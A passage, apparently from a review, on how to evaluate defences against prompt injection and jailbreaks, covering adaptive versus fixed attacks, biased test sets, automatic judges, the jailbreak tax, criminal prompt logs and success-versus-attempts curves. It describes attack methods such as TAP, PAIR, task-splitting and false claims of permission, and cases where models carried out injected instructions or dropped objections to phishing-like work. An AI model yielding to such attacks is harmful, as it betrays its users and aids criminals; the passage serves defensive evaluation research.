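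The prompt with examples of attacks moved most in the rankings, from fourth best under oblivious attack to worst under adaptive attack. TAP was the strongest algorithm against it in both cases and took 1,620 queries each time to find its best trigger. Since neither the algorithm nor the number of queries changed, the rise from 67.6% to 98.4% must come from targeting the defended system, apart from some luck in the search.

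Two of the defences look better under adaptive attack, but that doesn't show they are more secure, because an attacker can always try the old trigger as well. The classifier that reads the retrieved text therefore lets through at least 68.2% of attacks, despite its adaptive rate of 14.8%, and the perplexity filter lets through at least 99.8%. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the oblivious one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and algorithm. Shi and colleagues suspect that the other eight resemble gradient masking, with the defence giving the search a noisy or uneven score to follow. Counting the higher rate in each row, the perplexity filter is the weakest defence and the prompt with examples is next.

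The top two defences stay the same however one counts. The most effective classifier reads only the user's request and Gemini's response, not the planted text, and checks whether the request makes such a response plausible. However the trigger is reworded, the attack still needs an action that the user didn't ask for. The classifier is like the detector in two dimensions that measured only $x$. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wanted to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think that the warning and the classifiers may suit this simple scenario too well, since the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and could do worse against an attack with several steps.

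### Training Gemini on the attacks

Shi and colleagues next used their attacks to train Gemini 2.5. They had a model write thousands of variations on successful triggers and collected Gemini's responses to them with the warning in place. They used the best classifier to discard responses that followed the trigger, then fine-tuned Gemini on the rest, in which it ignored the trigger and did what the user wanted. After fine-tuning, Gemini behaved without the warning roughly as it had with it. The researchers also trained the model on attacks by reinforcement learning.

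The fine-tuning appeared very effective when tested with old triggers. On 1,799 prompts with triggers optimised against Gemini 2.0 and tools that the fine-tuning had not covered, attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They then ran the three algorithms again, directly on the new model, and success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. For email, which the training data included, TAP fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, Actor-Critic from 66.2% to 40.8% and Beam Search from 74.8% to 4.2%. Training also helped with the calendar, which the training data left out. Beam Search no longer worked there at all, and Actor-Critic fell from 96.8% to 59.6%. But TAP only fell from 100% to 94.6%, so an attacker who ran it again on the new model could still steal the passport number through the calendar nearly every time.

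The 18% is an average over a large collection of prompts, while the 94.6% is for the single best trigger in one scenario, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on attack data. That would have required a copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data.

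Adding the warning, a paragraph of text, to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning. Shi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of defence together, because the training protects only against attacks like those it included.

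### Low fixed rates in 2026

By June 2026, designers had started to run adaptive attacks on one another's defences in their own papers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The rate rose most against PIGuard, from 5.7% to 50.0%.

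The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but adaptive attacks needed too many resources to run on all of them, so He and colleagues chose 40 on which a fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model. An adaptive attack could therefore do better simply because its cases were easier. Comparing the defended versions with the undefended model within each set of attacks helps account for this, because both faced the same cases.

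| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks, average of five | Adaptive attacks, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard stopped nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would have worked without it, but on average none of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks had no advantage over the fixed ones on the undefended model, so the choice of cases can't explain the difference. MetaSecAlign stayed more effective, stopping about 60% of the adaptive attacks that would have worked without it. With only 40 cases, each case changes the result of a single attack by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

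The highest attack success rate against MetaSecAlign in He and colleagues' tests was 25.0%, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. Nasr and colleagues' search allowed up to 800 queries per case, while He and colleagues' version allowed only 200. The two studies also used different models, cases and programs to write the attacks. As with fixed tests, a success rate from one adaptive test can't be assumed to hold under other conditions.

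RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains a model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. Shi and colleagues' best classifier uses the same idea, but in RETA the model doing the checking has read the planted text. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than 3 of the 40 cases (7.5%). In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. RETA's designers chose the attacks, and nobody had yet attacked it with the larger budget, so 7.5% is a lower bound on how often an attack could succeed.

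In tests of different training data, the strongest search succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B in 57.5% of cases. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.0%. Training on attacks from a program rewarded for finding new strategies reduced it to 17.5%, and adding the check to the training brought it to 7.5%. In an earlier trial without the reward for novelty, the attacking program converged on two ways of presenting its injections. The model trained on them became slightly more vulnerable to a kind of attack it had not seen, with the success rate rising from 25.7% to 30.7%.

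### Attempts, skill and knowledge

None of the comparisons so far shows what extra attempts are worth on their own. A benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 comes closest. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as persuading a paper reviewer to accept a submission. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered what had happened in each. The defender started afresh every time. In the first round, attacks succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 in none of their 315 contests each, and against Gemini in 1.0%. By the fifteenth round the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly different range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

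These rates come from cutting the same recorded contests off at different points, so the attacker and the algorithm are identical. But every extra round gives the attacker both another attempt and more information. If each attempt had the same small chance $p$ of success and the attacker learned nothing, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

The first-round rate over all 945 contests was about 0.3%, which would give 4.7% without learning. The actual rate was 11.4%, which suggests that learning matters, although three successes are too few to estimate $p$ reliably.

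Jain and colleagues also tested whether it helps attackers to see their earlier attempts and the replies. On three scenarios, attackers who could see both won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could see neither won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a large difference. Extra attempts helped little here without memory. The test does not show whether the replies or the attacker's own record mattered more. A model with no memory may write much the same message 15 times, and seeing its past failures would be enough to make it try something else.

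The attacker's skill is easier to isolate because all three models had the same instructions, targets and number of rounds. As attackers, Opus won 16.8% of its contests, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. A tester who used GPT-5.4 alone would have found all three defenders fairly secure. Some of this difference may come from models refusing to write attacks, so the figures are not a ranking of ability alone. In a public competition built on the same scenarios, every entrant had to use the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and could change only the program around it. The best and worst attacking programs differed by 23.3 percentage points.

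Results from He and colleagues also show the effect of the attack algorithm, though less clearly because the query budgets were unequal. On the same 40 cases with no defence, their six adaptive attacks succeeded between 17.5% and 57.5% of the time. The attack with 260 queries per case reached 35.0% and the one with 200 reached 57.5%, so the number of queries cannot explain the whole range.

The three attacker models in Jain and colleagues' benchmark together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. They also had three times as many contests, so the gain could come from the variety of attackers or from the number of contests. Telling which would require giving the best attacker as many contests as all three had together.

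Replaying an attack that someone else has developed involves no learning. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests unchanged. The inputs worked again 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally succeeded against, and 11.8% of the time on the other two models. Inputs developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Replays sometimes failed even on the original model because models do not give the same reply every time.

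The clearest evidence that knowing a defence's design helps an attacker comes from the MELON experiment, where giving the same search the paper and the code raised its success rate from 76% to 95%. Shi and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of optimising against the defended system instead of the undefended one. In He and colleagues' test, the prompt for the strongest search describes the target only as an agent whose behaviour the attacker can observe, so whatever that search learned about PIGuard or MELON came from feedback. The reinforcement-learning attacks on Circuit Breakers, StruQ, RPO and Data Sentinel do not separate the effect of design knowledge from that of trial and error, because the attacking model had read the section of each paper that explains the defence, could make many attempts and learned from all of them.

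Knowing about a defence does not always help the attacker. In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, letting the defender remember earlier rounds lowered the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, presumably because a defender that has refused a request can recognise the next version of it. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to take account of this memory, the rate fell again, to 14.8%. With 54 contests in each group, some of the second drop could be chance, but the new instructions did not produce the rise a tester would expect from an adaptive attack. The higher figure, 31.5%, is the better estimate of how vulnerable that defender is.

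## How a test can make a defence look worse than it is

When a test makes a defence look weaker than it is, the cause is how the tester picked the cases, set the rules or scored the results, rather than the strength of the attack.

### Test sets built against one defence

Suppose defence A fails against 50 of 1,000 attack prompts and defence B fails against 200, independently of each other. A researcher working on A saves the 50 prompts that beat it and publishes them as a benchmark. Another group then uses the benchmark to compare the two defences. A fails against all 50 prompts and B against about 10, so A appears to fail five times as often as B, although B fails four times as often as A on the original 1,000 prompts.

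| Prompts in the test | Number | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 5% | 20% |
| Those that beat A | 50 | 100% | 20% |
| Those that beat B | 200 | 5% | 100% |
| Those that beat either | 240 | 21% | 83% |

A benchmark built from prompts that beat defence A compares an attack aimed at A with an attack transferred to the other defence, which can make A look worse than it is. This effect can be large. Jain and colleagues' replayed inputs worked nearly six times as often on the model they came from as on the others. Pooling the prompts that beat either defence restores the correct ratio between the two success rates, though both rates are too high.

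In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the same bias in reading tests for language models. They made four standard tests harder by removing the easy questions. To find these, they trained many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations and dropped the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They did this with each of 18 models as the filter, then ranked all 18 on each filtered test.

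Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test with three possible answers, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. A model built from the same pretrained model as the filter typically fell several places and never rose.

Writing questions to fool a particular model produces a similar bias. In two rounds of one such collection, the writers targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues found that most other models scored at about chance on those questions, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Choosing questions because a model gets them wrong can push its score below chance, which ignorance alone cannot do.

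The filtered tests also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A collection of successful jailbreaks may have a similar problem, because selecting prompts that were scored as successful also selects borderline replies and scoring mistakes. Phang and colleagues advise testing many models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the model that shaped it.

### Defenders who never respond

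Most tests keep the defence fixed while the attacker learns. But a deployed service can end a suspicious session, close an account or retrain its filter, so a test that omits these responses may overstate how often attackers succeed.

The game Gandalf gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Players try to make a language model reveal a password, and each level has a different defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised version of the game that collected about 280,000 prompts. The last level combined a long protective prompt, a check for certain strings and a second model that looked for attacks. Of the players who tried this level, 2.9% beat it when the model was a general chatbot, 6.3% when the model only summarised text, and 6.4% when the model would discuss only wizards.

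Narrow applications appear harder to attack when measured by the average number of levels solved, although the figures above suggest the opposite. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the wizard chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. Players had to beat every earlier level to reach the last one, so those who reached it in the harder versions of the game were probably more skilled. Judging the applications by the last level alone would therefore make the better-protected ones look worse.

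Pfister and colleagues then calculated that, with the combined defence, ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no fixed defence had caught. This rule works because the defence flags the player's earlier attempts, so the session ends before the player finds a prompt it would miss.

Such a rule also cuts off innocent users. If a filter flags each message independently with probability $f$, the chance that a session of $n$ messages reaches a limit of $T$ flags is

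$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{n}{k}f^k(1-f)^{n-k}$$

If a filter ends a session at the third flag, a user whose messages are flagged 1% of the time has a 0.1% chance of losing a 20-message session. The chance rises to 32% for a user flagged 10% of the time, who might be a customer asking an IT helpdesk about passwords. An attacker flagged 60% of the time will almost certainly lose the session.

To measure how many legitimate sessions would be blocked, Pfister and colleagues randomly combined 60 legitimate prompts that they had written to cause false alarms. Real users of most services would probably lose fewer sessions. The 75% is also uncertain, because it describes players who faced no such limit when they wrote their prompts. An attacker who knew about the limit could send fewer obvious attempts or start a new session after two flags.

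Retraining takes longer than ending a session but can protect every user at once. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how quickly a filter could learn to stop new jailbreaks. They assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak only after the reply had gone out. The defender saw one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then attempted 1,000 variations per strategy, and the researchers fine-tuned an input filter on the results and harmless prompts.

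The success rate fell by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new attacks of the same kinds. It fell by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions, such as a request in Morse code where the filter had been shown other ciphers. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Using the variations lowered the average success rate across both sets from 12% to about 1.3%.

However, the altered versions were fixed in advance, and nobody optimised new attacks against the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may find ways to exploit it. The results show that a provider can quickly block a known method, but the test did not measure how long an attacker would take to find another.

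How much a frozen test misleads also depends on whether the harm accumulates over time or can come from a single answer. A spammer who needs a jailbreak to work for a month loses most of the benefit if the provider patches it in two days. But two days may be far too long if a single answer could cause a disaster. A frozen test is also right for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot update other people's copies.

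### Rules that favour the attacker

Whether a rule is too generous depends on which attacker the test specifies. An employee who can read a filter's logs may see its exact scores, while a member of the public may see only a refusal.

The search that Nasr and colleagues ran would have less information to work with against a service that hides its filter's scores, and would probably need more queries. Hiding the scores makes less difference when anyone can download the filter, since an attacker can read the scores from a private copy.

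A test that ignores query limits can make a defence look much worse than it is. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with 20 attempts has less than a 10% chance. The attacker needs 200 attempts on average, so if the operator closes an account after three failures, the attack takes about 67 accounts. Getting that many is easy if accounts are free, but hard if each one requires a new phone number or a business contract.

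A large query budget does not always explain a high success rate. For every defence that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least half of the search's successes came within 50 queries. If a paper reports how many queries each success took, readers can apply their own limit.

In some fields the attacker may get no responses from the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that operators do not build network intrusion detectors for outsiders to query, and that real attackers do not have access to a deployed model's gradients. The features these detectors measure are also tightly linked, so an attacker cannot change one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar argument, particularly about detectors that keep changing.

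*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) observes that the model is often only one part of the protection. A case study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers. The first layers aim to stop attacks that work at scale, including ones that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system's response is also delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. A researcher who attacks the deep-learning model alone skips most of these obstacles.

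Tests of language models give attackers freedoms that tests of image classifiers never did. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker enter any text, and sometimes let the attacker fine-tune the model. An attacker who could fine-tune an image classifier could trivially defeat it by training it to give wrong answers. Fine-tuning is a realistic threat to a downloadable model, but not to a service that accepts only prompts.

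### Attacks that get through and achieve little

An attack can get past every defence and still be useless to the attacker. Altering a virus to avoid detection can stop it from running, so the attack program used by Tong and colleagues checked that its PDF files still did harm. Similarly, a jailbreak can get a model to reply instead of refusing, but the reply may be wrong, vague or empty.

In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades the quality of jailbroken replies as well as whether the model refused. They also found that applying jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions lowered the models' scores. However, a language model did the grading, and even a person may not be able to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

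Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told some models in a system prompt not to discuss mathematics or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic problems, for example by replacing apples with bombs, to trigger the model's existing safety training. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

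If $B$ is a model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $A$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{B-A}{B}$$

Because $A$ leaves out refusals, the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works. An attacker cares about both. If a jailbreak gets an answer to 90% of requests and 10% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets a correct answer to only 9% of requests.

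Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school arithmetic problems. After PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another, got past a ban on answering maths questions, the model's accuracy fell by as much as 91%, to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced accuracy by more than 80%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced it only a little. A simple instruction cancelling the ban did not reduce accuracy at all, so the ban itself had not damaged the model's mathematics.

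The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, did not track the attacks' success rate. Some attacks got answers equally often but differed greatly in how many were right. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the related attack TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude answered correctly in that form, to check that the strange wording was not causing the drop.

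Adaptive tests often use searches like PAIR and TAP, so these results suggest that counting every answer as a success could make a defence look far weaker than it is against someone who needs correct answers. But the tax varies with the attack, and a determined attacker would choose one with a low tax. The tax may also have shrunk. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was no smaller for the largest Llama 3.1 model than for the smallest, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that newer models keep their abilities when jailbroken. These are reasons not to lower a success rate automatically to allow for bad answers.

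Lower-quality output usually doesn't make a prompt injection less successful. If the attacker wants an agent to forward an email, a clumsily worded message sent to the right address is a complete success.

### Errors by automatic judges

A large test can produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually have a program or another language model judge which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes when it reduces human labels to two categories. A stricter rule would give a lower success rate for the same replies.

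Two figures describe a judge's mistakes. Precision is the share of replies it flags that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. If the true success rate is $t$, the judge will report

$$m = t\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated the attacks' success rate by about 17%. Three general chat models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls from 0.06 to 0.65. Even the highest of those recalls combined with the lowest precision would understate the rate by about 20%. Depending on the judge, the same replies could therefore make a defence look slightly worse or much better than it is.

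An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. Adding harmless framing around a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, and a single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of this. A judge that makes this mistake records a working attack as a failure, which makes the defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that defences using a filter similar to the judge also look too good, because the filter has already removed whatever the judge would flag.

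False alarms do the most damage when a test counts a request as broken after any one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose that a defence is perfect and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. After 800 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{800}\approx 0.9997$$

If the judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes, even a perfect defence can appear to fail on almost every request. Each extra attempt is another chance for this error, so it most inflates the measured success rate of the attack with the largest budget.

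*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how a judge's mistakes can inflate the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. Multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack moved Best-of-N from first place to last. The correction is rough, but it suggests that most of Best-of-N's apparent successes were the judge's mistakes.

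The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak whose success rate, according to a rule-based judge, was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes giving the judging model several simpler tasks instead of asking for one open-ended verdict, which reduces false alarms but misses some real jailbreaks.

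The Gandalf game needs no judge because a player wins by typing the correct password. A test with a goal this easy to check can avoid a judge's mistakes.

### What real attackers do

Even a test with fair rules and accurate scoring might simulate an attacker who does not exist. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages differed from anything in the detector's training data. In the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

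Knowledge of the subject also helped more than algorithms in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so counting queries alone would miss any extra time the winners spent thinking.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should include human effort when they measure the resources an attack requires, and that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that many supposedly real-world attacks were demonstrations by academics who meant no harm, or would not have helped a real criminal achieve their aims.

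This is good evidence that attackers rarely used gradients, but it cannot show that none did. A phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not be among the 9,000 uncertain ones, and a successful attacker has no reason to report an incident. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

An attacker can also adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best ones, a search much like that of a gradient attack.

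Newer evidence comes from prompt logs recovered from the computers of criminals who used language models. Cisco's security researchers analysed the logs in Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, which Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, dates to August 4, 2026. The attackers usually claimed to own the systems they were targeting or to have permission. Others called the work a security contest, or split it into pieces that looked innocent separately. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

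The logs support the view that typical attackers are less sophisticated than those in an academic test. Simple claims usually worked, so attackers had little reason to try anything harder. If an attacker succeeds by lying about having permission, we can't tell what they would do once a model stopped accepting the lie.

Some of the users did adapt. One, who was building tools to flood websites with traffic, kept offering new explanations as the model objected, although the model had already supplied the basic tools. Another ran a bulk-mail operation that the model had called close to phishing. The user disputed this on legal grounds, then claimed that the recipients were former customers, and the model withdrew its objection. Both users changed their approach in response to the model's replies, though neither used an algorithm to do so.

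In logs recovered by Talos, one user whose requests a model refused switched to an uncensored model that did the work. For such an attacker, a success rate against the first model overstates the harm that a better defence would prevent, because the same help is available elsewhere. The logs are unlikely to be representative, because Talos could recover them only through their owners' mistakes, and more careful attackers may work differently.

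### Attacks that the unskilled can reuse

The usual reply to these arguments is that only one person has to do the difficult part. If developing an attack costs $D$, running it costs $c$ each time and people use it $n$ times, the average cost per use is

$$\frac{D}{n}+c$$

An attack that costs $2,000 to develop and 5 cents to run averages 25 cents a use over 10,000 uses. People can copy it without knowing anything about the defence. Once someone has published a working attack, a typical user's lack of skill is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

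According to Peng and colleagues, people publicly broke representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, within hours of its release. Talos describes a related case from ordinary hacking. An operator with modest programming skills took public code for exploiting a flaw in web software and used AI to build it into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The system's target list had 9,180 addresses, and the recovered files appeared to contain data from 54 of them. Although the flaw was not in a machine-learning defence, the case shows how little skill someone may need to turn published research into a working attack.

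Automation also reduces $D$, the cost of developing the attack. For example, Shi and colleagues produced cheap triggers for Gemini, and agents designed the search algorithms in *Claudini*. Talos reports that the toolkit Hephaestus divided hacking campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, which ran them unattended. Skill still mattered, since the logs showed that novices often ended up with tools they could not repair or improve. But if testers exclude an expensive attack because no criminal would pay for it, their test may be out of date within months.

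Publishing an attack also gives the defender an example to learn from. In Peng and colleagues' test, one example of each strategy was enough to stop most attacks of the same kinds. So $n$ may stay small if the provider notices the attack and patches the model quickly. Copies of a downloadable model don't get the patch unless their owners install it, so an attack on them can stay useful for as long as people run those copies.

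## What a sound test of a defence reports

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects advice for designers, reviewers and readers on testing defences against adversarial examples. Later papers extend that advice to other kinds of defence, including those for language models. One way to apply it is to test a defence against a series of attackers, each of whom knows more or can learn more than the last, and to claim only what each result supports.

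### Six tests

| Attack | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|
| Fixed set | The defence stops these known attacks |
| Transferred from the bare model | It stops this attack by someone who ignores the defence |
| Developed on a copy of the defence | It stops this attack by someone who knows the design but has neither the parameters nor any feedback |
| Standard attack on the defended system | A general-purpose search found no way through within its budget |
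| Attack designed for the defence | People who looked for this defence's weak points could not exploit them within their budget |
| Skilled people | These people failed, given their hours, rewards and information |

The tests generally cost more further down the table, so it makes sense to start at the top. If a list of old jailbreaks beats a defence, there is no need to hire people to attack it.

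Stopping after the top row is still a common mistake. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections against each defence, tested ten defences for agents. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the new ones succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts.

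Transferred attacks take little computation, but a tester can easily run them wrongly. Suppose an attack fools the bare model on 60 of 100 photographs. Some attack software returns the other 40 unaltered, so the defence gets credit for recognising 40 ordinary photographs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which studies image defences that adjust themselves to each input, advises testers to transfer the altered versions that came closest to fooling the bare model. It also says the attack designed for the defence should be the strongest, so a simpler attack that does better is a warning sign, as it was with masked gradients.

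Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks on thirteen image defences by reading each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, looking for more in the source code, and building attacks to test those ideas. Listing the ideas tried is much more useful than reporting only that the attack was adaptive, because readers can see what the testers overlooked.

The defence must also be finished before this test begins. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in ordinary machine learning, which a developer should not use for training. If the designers then repair the defence, they need to test it with a new attack, like the ones Du and colleagues ran on their repaired version.

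A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as broken if any of them works. If $s_a(x_i)$ is 1 when attack $a$ works on input $x_i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the success rate over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\, s_a(x_i)$$

If a test counts an image as broken when any attack succeeds on it, three attacks that each work on a different 30 of 100 images give a success rate of 90%, although each attack alone reaches only 30%.

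### Success and the number of attempts

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

So a defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can try a hundred times.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude when no attack succeeds. A defence that fails on 3% of attempts would still survive 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time, so 100 failed attacks are only just enough to make a failure rate that high unlikely. An attacker who made 100 such attempts against this defence would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

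However, repeats of a fixed attack are not independent. The same prompt tends to get much the same reply from the same model, and attacks succeed more easily on some requests than on others. Suppose an attack always works on one request in 100 and never on the rest. It succeeds on 1% of attempts, and after 100 attempts per request it has still succeeded on 1% of requests. If it instead has a 2% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, the average is again 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts per request it has succeeded on 43% of requests. If the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, differences between requests always bring the share below the 63% expected from a 1% chance on every request.

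Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker whose chance of success rises steadily from 0.02% on the first attempt to 2% on the hundredth has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Applying the formula to the first-attempt rate would predict a 2% chance of at least one success.

A tester should measure the whole curve of attack success against number of attempts, because the rate after many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate after one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and the targets equally hard, the rate would have grown from 4.7%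 to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate grew more slowly, probably because some targets resisted almost everything the tool tried.

Anthropic published a more detailed breakdown in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the card breaks down attack success rates by type of system, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards are on. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. A single average would hide this difference between systems, so a buyer needs the figure for the system they plan to run.

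Later cards also treat prompt injection separately. Anthropic's card of June 2026 has sections on outside testers, on adaptive attacks on different kinds of system, and on a live programme that pays people for successful attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in the November card too. The summary of a June card from Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. A buyer can use this ranking to compare models, but not to work out how many attempts an attacker would need.

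A report should also state which model version and safeguards the testers attacked. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test or even tell which version it covered. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of protection, so a success rate measured on one does not apply to the other.

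### Paid attackers against Constitutional Classifiers

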